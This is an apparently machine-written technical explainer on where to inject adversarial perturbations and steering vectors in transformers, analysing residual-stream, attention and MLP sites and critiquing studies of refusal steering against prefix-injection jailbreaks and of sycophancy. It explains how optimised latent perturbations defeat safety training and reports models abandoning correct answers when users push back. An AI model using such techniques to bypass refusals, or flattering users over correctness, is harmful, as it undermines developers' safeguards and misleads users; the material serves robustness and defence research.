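# Choosing where to inject adversarial perturbations inside a transformer

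## Where a perturbation can enter a transformer

A transformer language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To make each prediction, it computes at least one vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token in every layer. Anyone who has the model's weights can change these activations during a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to output. A perturbation is a vector, or one vector per token position, that a researcher adds to the activations. It is adversarial when the researcher chooses it to produce behaviour that the model's developers trained it to avoid.

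Adding a perturbation vector requires choosing a site, which is the place in the computation where the vector is added, and the token positions that receive it. The same vector, added one matrix multiplication earlier or one token later, can pass through a different part of the network and affect a different part of the reply.

### The block and its sites

Models of the GPT and Llama type consist of a stack of blocks with the same structure, which researchers also call layers. Write xᵢ for the vector that enters a block at token position i. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the block as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

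uᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ′ = uᵢ + MLP(uᵢ)

Attn is the attention sublayer, the only part of the block that moves information between positions. MLP is a small feed-forward network (a "multilayer perceptron") that works on each position separately. The result xᵢ′ enters the next block. After the last block, a matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Each sublayer computes a vector at each position and adds it to a running total called the residual stream. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an interpretability publication, describes both attention and feed-forward sublayers as reading from the stream and writing back to it by addition. The vector that attention adds is the attention output, and the vector that the feed-forward network adds is the MLP output. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) calls the attention output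 a "write site" because it holds the layer's new contribution before it is added to the stream.

The equations omit the normalisation that each sublayer first applies to its input in a "pre-norm" block, the standard design today. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for a common variant, RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then applies a learned scale to each entry. Doubling the input leaves the result unchanged, so the sublayers respond to the direction of the stream vector but not its length. A perturbation of a given length changes the direction of a short stream vector more than that of a long one, so the perturbation's length means little without the length of the vector it is added to.

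A perturbation can also enter inside the attention sublayer. From the normalised stream at each position, every attention head (one of several parallel units in the sublayer) computes three shorter vectors by matrix multiplication: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. For position i, the head takes the dot product of qᵢ with the key at each position j up to i, divides by the square root of the head's dimension, and passes the scores through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights aᵢⱼ that sum to one. The head's result is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, so keys affect how much weight each position gets, and values are the content that the weights mix. The block joins the results of all heads and multiplies them by an output matrix to produce the attention output.

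| Site | Vector that changes | What the change can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | xᵢ, or uᵢ between the two sublayers | the sublayers that follow in the block, and every later block |
| Attention output | Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ) | the sum uᵢ, and through it the same block's MLP and every later block |
| MLP output | MLP(uᵢ) | the sum xᵢ′, and through it every later block |
| Keys and values | kⱼ and vⱼ in one layer | that layer's attention at positions from j onward, and whatever follows from it |

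Ordinarily, the keys and values in the last row contain no information that the residual stream in the first row lacks. Qasim and colleagues proved that keys and values are fixed functions of the residual stream at the same layer and position, and recomputed them with zero error in six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. (In layers whose attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens, the keys also depend on the position within the window.) Perturbing the stream preserves this relation because the keys and values change with it, but perturbing the keys or values directly breaks it, so later tokens attend to a key-value pair that doesn't match the stream at the position it came from.

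### Positions, prefill and the cache

Take the prompt "Time flies", the example in Sebastian Raschka's *kv cache*. A chat model does not receive the two words bare. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, a chat is still a single sequence of tokens, and a template inserts control tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins or ends. With a simplified template the sequence looks like this:

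| Position | Token | Kind of position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker that opens the user's turn | prompt (template) |
| 2 | Time | prompt (user's text) |
| 3 | flies | prompt (user's text) |
| 4 | marker that closes the user's turn | prompt (template) |
| 5 | marker that opens the assistant's turn | prompt (template), final prompt position |
| 6 | fast | generated |
| 7 | whatever comes next | generated |

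Real chat templates often use several tokens for one marker, and some have no marker for the assistant's turn. Either way, the final prompt position usually holds a template token rather than part of the user's message. This position matters more than its content suggests, because the model's output there predicts the first token of the reply.

The model handles the sequence in two phases. During prefill, it processes positions 1 to 5 together. A causal mask stops each position from attending to later ones, so position 3 can draw only on positions 1 to 3. During decoding, the model picks "fast", runs that token through all the layers, picks the next token, and repeats. Hugging Face's *Caching* notes that, because of the mask, a token's representation never changes once the model has processed it. The software can therefore store every layer's keys and values in a KV cache and reuse them at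 each step. It doesn't need to store queries, because each query is used only while the model processes that query's token.

A perturbation applied once during prefill can affect every generated token through the key-value cache. Suppose a researcher perturbs the residual stream of a middle layer at position 3 of a five-token prompt. Positions 1 and 2 stay unchanged. Positions 3, 4 and 5 can all change from that layer upward, and so can the keys and values that higher layers cache for them. Every generated token then attends to those altered entries without any further intervention. Perturbing only position 5 affects the first generated token most directly. It also alters cached entries, unless the perturbation enters after the last attention sublayer, because no keys or values are computed after that point. To perturb generated positions, the researcher has to intervene again at each decoding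 step.

Attention can also carry perturbations from earlier positions into the final position, even when the hidden state there is clean. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, analyse a classifier whose defence repairs the hidden state only at the last position, while an attacker perturbs several earlier positions. They derive a lower bound on how far the next layer's attention output at the last position moves. The main term is the sum of the earlier perturbations after they pass through the value matrix, each weighted by the attention it receives. The bound subtracts one term for shifts in the attention weights and another for imperfect repair. When the main term is large, the earlier perturbations still affect the last position in the next layer, however well the defence repairs it.

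### Finding an optimised perturbation

Split the model at the chosen site into a lower part f, which turns the prompt x into activations f(x), and an upper part g, which turns activations into predictions. Let L be the loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to a specified answer. Researchers then search for a perturbation δ in one of two ways. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used an untargeted search, which raises the loss on the desired answer y:

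maximise L(g(f(x) + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted one, which lowers the loss on a particular undesired answer ỹ:

minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) over δ, under the same kind of limit

In the example, an untargeted perturbation makes "fast" unlikely without specifying what replaces it. A targeted one might make "south" likely. In safety work, y is typically a refusal or another harmless reply, and ỹ is the reply developers want to prevent.

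The norm budget ε is the maximum size of the perturbation. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) notes that size is usually measured by the L2 norm, or Euclidean length. Without a budget, perturbing the activations would tell us little, because a large enough vector can overwhelm whatever the prompt contributed to them.

Budgets from different experiments are hard to compare, partly because some researchers state an absolute length and others a fraction of the activation's own length. Bosco and Srinivasan used both conventions. In transformers they added the same direction at the same absolute magnitude to two different sites (a matched-magnitude comparison), and in a recurrent model they perturbed each site's activation by the same fraction of its length. The total perturbation also depends on how many positions and layers are perturbed. If ε limits the vector at each position separately,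 perturbing n positions allows a total length of √n times ε. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers at once, each with its own budget, and restricted δ to the prompt positions because their attacker and their model trained on different replies to the same prompt.

The usual search method is projected gradient descent, which repeats three steps while the model's weights stay fixed:

1. Run the model with the current δ (zero or random at the start), compute the loss, and work backwards through the network to find its gradient, the direction in which a small change to δ raises the loss fastest.
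2. Move δ a short distance along the gradient, or against it in a targeted search.
3. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε. This is the projection.

An untargeted step is δ ← Π(δ + η∇L), where η is the step size and Π the projection. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established the method in this field by applying it to image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better. This matters when comparing sites, because a weak result at one site is informative only if the search there came close to the best perturbation available. But the evidence comes from pixels in small image datasets, and the search may not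 work as well on the keys of a language model. The method also requires a lot of computation. He and colleagues estimate that eight steps take about two-thirds of the computation in a training run that uses such attacks.

A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to the activations for many prompts. It is often the difference between the mean activations on two sets of prompts, as in *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026). An optimised perturbation, by contrast, is found for one prompt by searching for the worst case, and it may take a different value at every position.

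### Why perturb activations when attackers type text

Most people who attack a deployed model can only send it text. Casper and colleagues are concerned with failures that nobody found before release, namely new kinds of jailbreak (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and trojans (hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off). They state that the threat they have in mind is "*not* an attacker that has access to the latent space", that is, to the activations. The space of possible prompts is too large to search for these failures. Tokens are also discrete, so gradients can make small changes to activations but not to words. Casper and colleagues also hypothesize that deeper layers encode the input in a more compressed and abstract form, so a small perturbation there may trigger the mechanism behind a failure even when no one knows the prompt that would do it.

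Latent adversarial training trains a model against such perturbations. An inner loop searches for a δ that makes the model misbehave, and an outer loop then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well with δ in place. Sheshadri and colleagues found that this also made models harder to jailbreak with text.

Casper and colleagues note in a footnote that real inputs cannot produce every possible state of the activations. This is a weakness in the argument, though they count it as an advantage, since a search over more states than text can reach may catch failures that a search over known prompts misses. It may also find failures that no text could cause, and training a model against those is wasted effort. The search also does not cover everything that text can do, because a budget of ε confines it to the neighbourhood of one prompt's activations. A jailbreak that rewrites the whole prompt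 may produce activations far outside that neighbourhood.

### Three yardsticks

A comparison of sites or positions needs a measure of success, and the literature has three that matter here.

The most common criterion is attack strength at acceptable coherence. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which a judge, often another language model, finds that the model produced the behaviour the attacker sought. Cheng and colleagues count replies that get past refusal, while Bosco and Srinivasan count replies that a safety classifier labels unsafe. The four automated judges in the latter study reached only 72.8% agreement. Sheshadri and colleagues checked their grader by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the "successful" attacks were false positives. Sample size adds more noise. On 100 prompts, a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true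 rate of about 40% to 60%. Small gaps between studies are therefore not meaningful. Coherence matters because strong perturbations can reduce a model to repetition or gibberish, which defeats a refusal without giving the attacker anything. Bosco and Srinivasan kept their steering below the strength at which the text degenerated.

Second, results may not transfer. A perturbation that works on one prompt may fail on another prompt or a different model, and a model hardened against perturbations may not resist attacks in text. He and colleagues relied on transfer to save computation by searching for perturbations on a copy of the model with a quarter of its MLP neurons removed, then applying them to the full model.

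The remaining criterion is how closely the perturbed activations, and the behaviour that follows, resemble what some actual prompt would produce. A norm budget is a poor measure of this because neurons have different ranges, so two perturbations of equal norm can differ greatly in how abnormal they are. Casper and colleagues concede that the size of a latent perturbation is difficult to interpret or to choose on principle. As a partial safeguard, they clipped every perturbed activation to the range between the smallest and largest values in the unperturbed batch. Clipping excludes extreme values, but it can still allow combinations of ordinary values that no text produces.

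## When adding to the residual stream, the attention output or the MLP output is the same operation

In a standard transformer block, adding a vector to the output of the attention or MLP sublayer gives the same forward pass as adding it to the residual stream just after that sublayer. Studies of activation attacks often list the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output as separate sites, but when the researcher only adds a vector, they differ mostly in name.

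### Why the sites coincide

Write aᵢ for the attention output at position i and mᵢ for the MLP output, so that uᵢ = xᵢ + aᵢ and xᵢ′ = uᵢ + mᵢ. Let d be the perturbation. Adding d to the attention output gives

xᵢ + (aᵢ + d) = (xᵢ + aᵢ) + d = uᵢ + d

which is the residual stream between the two sublayers with d added. The attention output affects the rest of the network only through this sum, so every later activation is the same in both cases. Adding d to the MLP output gives

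uᵢ + (mᵢ + d) = (uᵢ + mᵢ) + d = xᵢ′ + d

and this is the stream leaving the block, which is also the stream entering the next one.

In Modular's *Transformer block*, an implementation of GPT-2, the block adds the attention output to its unnormalised input, then adds the feed-forward output to the result. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compare the formula for adding a vector to the MLP output with the formula for adding one at the end of the block. The two formulas differ only in their brackets, and they note that the formulas can be identical when the vector is unrestricted.

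The search for an optimised perturbation is also the same at both sites. With an absolute budget ε, the attacker can add any vector d of length at most ε at either site. The loss is the same function of d, so its gradient is the same (∂L/∂aᵢ = ∂L/∂uᵢ). Projected gradient descent with the same starting point and step size therefore produces the same perturbations, up to rounding error. This is true whether the attacker perturbs one token or the whole prompt, because the argument applies to each position separately.

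There are five names for the places in a block where a vector can be added: the incoming stream, the attention output, the stream between the sublayers, the MLP output and the outgoing stream. Some of these names refer to the same place, so a model with L blocks has only 2L + 1 different places, one before the first block and one after each sublayer. With 32 blocks, that is 65 places under 160 names. Adding the same vector under two names for one place should make no difference, and Bosco and Srinivasan found roughly that when they held direction and absolute size fixed.

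### Two conditions

The derivation assumes that the intervention adds a vector to the activation at the site, rather than replacing or deleting it, and that the vector does not depend on that activation.

Unlike adding a vector, zeroing has different effects at different sites. Setting aᵢ to zero leaves uᵢ = xᵢ, so everything that earlier blocks wrote to the stream survives, while setting uᵢ to zero erases it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) studies models that control robots from images and instructions. In most of the models the researchers intervened on a layer's full output, but in SmolVLA they had to use the MLP output, because some of these models run inference through code that bypasses the usual layer wrapper. Two other models scored 0% after a single layer's full output was zeroed, and the paper treats such results as upper bounds on the layer's importance. In SmolVLA,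 zeroing removes only what the MLP wrote, so its results are not comparable.

The other condition fails for adapters, which are small trained functions that compute the added vector from the current activation. An adapter at the MLP output receives only mᵢ, while one at the end of the block receives the whole stream. As an extreme case, Adila and colleagues note that if the MLP's last matrix were zero, mᵢ would be zero for every input, and an adapter there could add only a constant. They placed adapters at the end of every block in four models and, averaged over six reasoning benchmarks, came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning. They attribute part of this result to the site, but acknowledge that their experiments do not fully separate its effect from that of intervening in every layer. They also trained a version with one fixed vector per layer. In a standard block, the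 site cannot matter for that version, because adding the same vectors to the MLP outputs would give the same model.

An optimised perturbation meets this condition because d is constant by the time the model runs with it. Extra constraints can still break the equivalence. The attention output and the stream have different ranges of values, so clipping of the kind Casper and colleagues used could reduce d at one site but not the other.

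Even when both conditions hold, the sites can differ depending on when the perturbation enters, how the researcher states the budget, whether the site restricts the available directions, and how the block is arranged.

### Timing

"Residual stream at layer 12" may mean the stream entering block 12 or the stream leaving it. Perturbing the entering stream at position i changes the queries, keys and values that the block computes there, which can change the attention output at every later position. Perturbing the attention output at position i changes the input to the block's MLP only at that position, and other positions are unaffected until the next block's attention.

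The gradients show the same thing. For the entering stream,

∂L/∂xᵢ = ∂L/∂uᵢ + Σⱼ (∂aⱼ/∂xᵢ)ᵀ ∂L/∂uⱼ, summed over positions j ≥ i

The first term is the whole gradient at the attention output. The sum is the extra influence the perturbation has by passing through attention.

In the last block, perturbing the attention output at any prompt position before the final one cannot affect the reply, because no attention sublayer remains to carry the change to later positions. Perturbing the residual stream as it enters that block can still affect the reply through the block's keys and values.

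For fixed steering vectors, the little evidence available suggests that one attention sublayer matters less than this might imply. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector at the penultimate layer left the next sublayer's attention pattern unchanged, so it could act there only through the values. Because attention weights sum to one, shifting the values at every position by the same amount shifts the attention output by that amount too, after the output projection. Passing through attention then has the same effect as adding a suitably projected vector just before the MLP. In a test of this, a new vector trained directly on the stream after attention matched the original's mean accuracy of 38.8%. The same test in another model also found no difference, but the paper could not determine whether the vector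 there bypassed attention or worked through several heads together.

That check covers only the end of the network. Cheng and colleagues steered refusal from the middle layers of three models and lost only 8.83% of the steering performance when they froze all attention scores at their unsteered values. This limits how much queries and keys can contribute, but the values could still change, so it does not show that the extra sublayer is unimportant. Both studies used one fixed vector at many positions. An optimised perturbation can differ between positions. When it does, the argument based on weights summing to one no longer applies, and the search can use the extra gradient terms wherever they help, so timing may matter more for such attacks than for steering vectors.

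### Budgets stated as percentages

Sublayer outputs are usually shorter than the stream they join, so a budget of 50% of the activation's own length allows a smaller push at the sublayer output. The lengths in this example are illustrative:

| | Residual stream after attention | Attention output |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the activation | 10 | 1.3 |
| Largest push at a 50% budget | 5 | 0.65 |
| That push as a share of the stream | 50% | 6.5% |
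| Largest change in the stream's direction | 30° | 3.7° |

Both pushes go into the same vector, uᵢ. An experiment with these budgets would compare a large push with a small one at the same place, and would probably make the residual stream look more vulnerable. Allowing a push of 5 at the attention output would take a budget of 385% there. The last row matters most, because normalisation discards the stream's length.

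Measured ratios vary widely. Bosco and Srinivasan report that the residual stream was 7.8 times as long as the sublayer output in Falcon-Mamba, a recurrent model, and 27.9 times as long as the attention output in the transformer Mistral-7B, each at the layer they used. A 50% budget at Mistral-7B's attention output therefore changes the stream by about 1.8% of its length. MLP outputs can be much longer relative to the stream. Adila and colleagues measured them at 40% to 70% of the length of the block's output across the layers of a Llama 3.2 model, so a 50% budget there would be 20% to 35% of the stream's length. Correcting for the handicap requires knowing the lengths in the particular model and layer.

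Adila and colleagues also conclude from their ratio that steering after the MLP can cover at most 70% of the change that fine-tuning makes. That limit may hold for an adapter whose output scales with its input. It does not hold for a free vector, which can be longer than the MLP output it is added to, and their appendix implies this.

Software can add to the confusion. TransformerLens, a library for reading and editing activations, has named "hooks" where a researcher's code can intervene. Its *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists one hook, `attn.hook_out`, as both the residual stream after attention and the attention output. Adding a fixed vector there has the same result under either description. But if a researcher sets the perturbation's size as a percentage of the stream's length, and mistakes the activation's length at this hook for the stream's length, the perturbation will be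 7.7 times too small with the numbers in the table.

### One head before the output projection

Inside the attention sublayer, the equivalence holds in one direction only. If zₕ is the result of head h, and Wₕ is the slice of the output matrix that belongs to that head, the attention output is

aᵢ = W₁z₁ + W₂z₂ + … + W_H z_H

Adding a vector δ to zₕ adds Wₕδ to the attention output, and so to the residual stream. Perturbing the stream directly can therefore reproduce any perturbation of a head exactly. Most perturbations of the stream can't be produced through a single head, because the vectors Wₕδ form a subspace with at most as many dimensions as the head has. In a layer with 32 heads that divide the model's width equally, one head reaches at most 1/32 of the stream's dimensions.

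The matrix Wₕ also distorts the perturbation budget. It stretches some directions and shrinks others, so a ball of radius ε in δ becomes an ellipsoid in the residual stream. The gradient with respect to δ is Wₕᵀ times the gradient at the attention output, and this multiplication discards every component that the head cannot produce. Perturbing all heads of a layer together usually makes every direction available again, but the budget is still distorted.

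Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026), in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, used this mapping in two models that answer questions about audio clips. They selected the heads whose attention to the audio was most closely related to whether the model answered correctly. They ran each clip, then silence of the same length, and took the difference in each selected head's result at the final prompt position. They multiplied each difference by the head's slice of the output matrix, averaged the results over the selected heads in the layer, and added a multiple of the average to the stream between attention and the MLP. The method computes new vectors for every clip, without optimisation. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose from 49.2% to 54.3% in Qwen2-Audio and from 64.5% to 67.8% in R1-AQA, while randomly chosen heads made almost no difference, so a few well-chosen heads can be enough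 to improve accuracy. Differences taken from the whole residual stream did better, at 57.3% and 69.4%, but they added those at the final layer, so the gap reflects the choice of layer as well as the wider choice of directions.

The rescaling by the output matrix may also explain a result in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026). The paper compares steering before the output projection with steering at the MLP output in a small Gemma model that writes software tests. Steering before the projection could be stronger without a collapse in quality, and the paper suggests that later layers can compensate better for a change made there. But the same steering strength can change the residual stream by different amounts at the two locations. Measuring the change in the stream in both cases would show whether the location has any separate effect.

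### Normalisation after a sublayer, and parallel blocks

Some models normalise a sublayer's output before adding it to the stream. The Hugging Face inference code for Gemma 2 defines four RMSNorm operations per layer, including one after attention and one after the feed-forward sublayer. The Gemma 2 code in MaxText, Google's library for training language models, also has an RMSNorm for the feed-forward output. With this design, the block computes uᵢ = xᵢ + Norm(aᵢ), so adding d to aᵢ is not the same as adding d to the stream, because Norm(aᵢ + d) is not Norm(aᵢ) + d.

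Leave aside the learned scales, and let n be the number of entries in the vector. RMSNorm then gives every output the length √n. For a small d, the change that reaches the stream is approximately

(√n / ‖aᵢ‖) × (the part of d perpendicular to aᵢ)

so the norm magnifies d if aᵢ is shorter than √n, shrinks it if aᵢ is longer, and removes the part that only lengthens or shortens aᵢ. However large d becomes, the change cannot exceed 2√n, the distance between two opposite vectors of length √n. An absolute budget before the norm is therefore a different budget from the same number in the stream. The equivalence returns if the researcher adds d after the norm. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module*, the hook named `hook_attn_out` normally refers to the output of the attention module, but the library can redirect it to the output of a norm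 that follows. Two experiments that report the same hook in different models may thus have perturbed different sides of a norm.

BERT, an older design, instead places its layer norms after attention and the MLP, according to TransformerLens' *transformer lens.components*. Each norm is applied to the sum of the residual stream and the sublayer's output. Adding a perturbation d to the attention output still equals adding d to that sum, but the norm rescales the result before the next sublayer receives it.

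In models with parallel blocks, more of the sites are equivalent. In GPT-J, Pythia, Phi and some Falcon models, attention and the MLP both take the stream entering the block as their input, and the block computes xᵢ′ = xᵢ + aᵢ + mᵢ. These models have no stream between the sublayers, so TransformerLens provides no hook for one. Adding d to the attention output doesn't change the input of the same block's MLP, so the result is xᵢ′ + d, the same as adding d to the MLP output. The stream entering the block remains a separate site, since a perturbation there changes the input of both sublayers. A parallel model with 32 blocks has 33 different places to add a vector, compared with 65 in the sequential design.

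## Measured differences between the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs

If adding a vector to the attention output is the same as adding it to the stream just after attention, an experiment that finds one of the two stronger must have treated them differently in some other way. Four recent studies compare sites directly. All of them steer the model along chosen directions, and none searches for the worst perturbation on a given prompt, so they measure how well a direction works at a site, not how much damage an attacker could do there. Three use fixed steering vectors, and the fourth recomputes its vectors at every token.

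Researchers who change the injection site tend to also change the layer, the absolute length of the added vector, and the place they estimate its direction from. Only one of the studies separates these changes.

### One direction and one size at two sites

Bosco and Srinivasan steer towards refusal, so a lower attack success rate means a stronger effect in their results. Their prompts contain a prefix injection, a jailbreak that dictates how the reply must begin. Without steering, this jailbreak succeeds on 98% of prompts in both the transformer Mistral-7B and the recurrent Falcon-Mamba-7B. A linear classifier checks each prompt once, and if it flags the prompt as harmful, the software adds a refusal direction in eight layers throughout generation. The direction is the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless ones.

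The site comparison used the same classifier and the same absolute perturbation size throughout, with 100 prompts in each of three arrangements. In the table, "sublayer output" means the attention output in Mistral and the recurrent sublayer's output in Falcon-Mamba. The figures are attack success rates, with 95% intervals for the first two rows.

| Site of the push | Source of the direction | Mistral-7B | Falcon-Mamba-7B |
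|---|---|---|---|
| Sublayer output | Sublayer output | 15% (9–23%) | 6% (3–13%) |
| Residual stream | Sublayer output | 23% (16–32%) | 6% (3–13%) |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 48% | 100% |

Changing where the perturbation was injected had little effect, but changing the source of its direction had a large effect. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the injection location is irrelevant.

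The evidence suggests only that, in one transformer and at one strength, choosing between the residual stream and the attention output made no large difference. The two figures for Falcon-Mamba are equal because, as the paper notes, each block in that model has only one sublayer, so the two sites are the same place. Mistral is the informative case. Its residual stream is taken at the output of the whole layer, so a perturbation added at the attention output reaches that layer's MLP, but one added to the stream does not. The rates at the two sites differed by 8 percentage points. Their intervals overlap, but this does not show that the rates are equal. If we treat the arms as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 19 points. The paper also reports that at other strengths either Mistral site can have the higher rate.

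One experiment gives some reason to expect a small gap between the two Mistral sites. Cheng and colleagues removed a refusal vector's direct effect on different parts of the network, one at a time. Removing it from the inputs to the attention values hurt steering more than removing it from the inputs to the MLPs. Perturbations at both Mistral sites reach the next layer's values, and the perturbation in the residual stream misses only one MLP in each steered layer.

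The 100% attack success for Falcon-Mamba in the last row of the table reflects a model that had stopped working. Only about a tenth of its replies were coherent when steered with the residual stream's own direction, and Llama Guard, the safety classifier used as judge, scored broken, repetitive text as compliance. In Mistral, the same kind of direction still cut attack success from 98% to 48%.

A direction estimated in the stream may be worse because the stream holds the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote, so a difference of means can pick up more than refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan found some evidence for this in jailbreaks that ask the model to play a persona. In both of their main transformers, the refusal and persona directions were nearly perpendicular at the attention output but had a cosine similarity between 0.52 and 0.76 in the stream. On Mistral, pushing towards refusal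 while removing the persona direction cut attack success from 97% to 5% at the attention output. Doing the same in the stream left attack success at 100%, because removing the persona direction also removed much of the refusal push.

### The MLP output as a control

Bosco and Srinivasan also steered at the MLP output, to check whether steering at the attention output works better because attention mixes information between positions. In this experiment they set the push as a fraction of the activation's length and estimated a separate direction at each site. The table gives the fraction that worked best while at least 90% of replies stayed coherent. The absolute push is the product of the two columns before it.

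| Model | Site | Activation length | Fraction | Absolute push | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Attention output | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 | 100% → 85% |
| Mistral-7B | MLP output | 1.33 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 100% → 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attention output | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 27.5% → 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MLP output | 1.69 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 27.5% → 2.5% |

Perturbing the MLP output worked about as well as perturbing the attention output in Llama and far better in Mistral, so mixing between positions cannot be what makes a site effective. The absolute sizes of the perturbations happen to be close within each model, which makes the comparison fairer than the budget rule guaranteed, although their directions still differ.

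Under the same rule, perturbing the residual stream gave no coherent reduction at any fraction from 0.25 upwards. Bosco and Srinivasan treat this as a real contrast between the stream and the sublayer outputs. But in these two models, adding a vector to the MLP output is the same as adding it to the stream leaving the block, so location cannot explain the different results. The remaining explanations are the size and direction of the push, and the sizes were very different. Mistral's stream has a length of 22.0, so the smallest push they tried there was 5.5, about eight times the push that worked at the MLP output.

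They then tried smaller pushes in the stream, with 40 prompts per setting. In Llama, a push along the stream's own direction, at 5% of the stream's length, cut attack success from 27.5% to 7.5% and kept every reply coherent. At 10% the text began to break down, and at 15% no reply was coherent. A direction estimated in the stream can therefore work, but only within a narrow range of sizes. At 5% it did at least as well as the direction from the attention output, which gave 20% attack success when added to the stream, a difference of five prompts. In Mistral, the attention direction did better. A 10% push in the stream left attack success at 72.5% with the attention direction and 92.5% with the stream's direction. At 25%, the attention direction still gave coherent text, while the stream's direction produced only broken text. The advantage of directions from sublayer outputs therefore looks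 like a tendency that varies between models.

The budget rule can matter more than the site. At Mistral's attention output, the best perturbation scaled to each token's activation norm left attack success at 85%, while a perturbation with the same fixed norm for every token reduced it to 14%. The paper does not explain the difference. The scaled rule may have done worse because it perturbs tokens less when their attention output has a small norm.

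A result from RWKV-6, another recurrent model, is harder to explain. Each of its blocks ends by adding the output of a "channel-mix" sublayer, the counterpart of the MLP, to the stream. Perturbing that output by a quarter of its length (about 13.5) cut attack success from 47.5% to 7.5%. Perturbing the stream at the end of the block by four times its length (about 2,100) left attack success at 47.5%, as did a random vector of the same size. Both perturbations enter the stream at the same point. Bosco and Srinivasan call the stream "inert" and attribute this to the perturbation's direction, but it would be surprising if a vector four times as long as the model's own activations had no effect, whatever its direction. Without an explanation, this result should count for little in a comparison of sites.

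### Sycophancy and attention heads

The other three studies favour attention. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, steered Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B away from one form of sycophancy, in which the model abandons a correct answer because the user doubts it. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to recognise sycophantic replies from the activations at each site. The steering direction was the probe's weight vector w, and they added

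α · σ · w/‖w‖

where α is a chosen strength. They do not define σ, but in the earlier head-steering method that they adapt, it is the standard deviation of the activations along the direction.

In Llama, steering the best attention heads cut the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 51.7% to 25.0%, while steering the MLP or the residual stream cut it only to about 44%. In Gemma, steering the heads cut the share from 40.7% to 34.4%, while steering either of the other two sites raised it slightly.

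The evidence from Gemma is weak. The reported percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, of which the models first answered 82 to 90 correctly. If so, Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Llama abandoned 44 of 85 without steering and 21 of 84 with it, which is hard to dismiss as chance.

This difference may come mostly from the directions used rather than the site. In Llama, random vectors brought the rate to 42.7% in the heads and 44.7% in the MLP, so the probe directions for the MLP and the stream did no better than random ones. The comparison was therefore between a good direction in the heads and useless directions at the other two sites. High probe accuracy did not ensure that steering worked. In Gemma, the best probe on the stream reached 99.6% accuracy, yet steering along stream probes did not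 reduce sycophancy.

The conditions also differed in which layers were steered and in the size of the perturbation. Genadi and colleagues ranked attention heads across the whole network by probe accuracy, then searched over both the number of heads and the steering strength. They steered the residual stream and the MLP mainly one layer at a time. In Llama, accuracy after the user's challenge fell from 41.5% with one steered MLP layer to 36.0% with four, but they kept the strength in each layer fixed, so the total perturbation grew with the number of layers.

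A perturbation in the residual stream can reproduce any perturbation in the attention heads, so it can match any result obtained by perturbing the heads. The Llama result shows that individual heads can be a good place to look for a direction.

### Diverging runs and the size of the push

*Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* introduces a method called STARS, which runs 20 generations in parallel and pushes their activations apart so that the outputs differ. It computes new vectors at every generated token. In the site comparison, with Gemma-1.1-2B-it writing software tests, the score was the share of the program's lines that at least one working test executed. At a sampling temperature of 1, the results were:

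| Strength setting C | Attention, before the output projection | MLP output or residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0% | 33.5% |
| 0.5 | 34.8% | 0.05% |

Attention performed far worse than the other site at the weaker setting. It performed better at the stronger setting because the other site's performance fell sharply, with only 26% of its tests free of syntax errors. The paper concludes that attention is the more robust site. Comparing each site at its better setting instead, the two are nearly level at temperatures of 0.6 and above, and attention leads by about 8 percentage points at 0.2 and 0.4.

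The collapse follows naturally from the budget rule. STARS places the 20 activations side by side in a matrix H and gives each added vector v a length of

‖v‖ = √C · ‖H‖₂

where ‖H‖₂ is the largest factor by which H can stretch a vector. If the runs have nearly identical activations, ‖H‖₂ is about √20 times the length of one of them. Each push is then 1.4 times as long as the activation at C = 0.1 and 3.2 times as long at C = 0.5. If the activations are all perpendicular and of equal length, the figures are 0.3 and 0.7. A push of that relative size is drastic in the full stream. Before the output projection, the rule applies to a different activation, and the output matrix then rescales the push.

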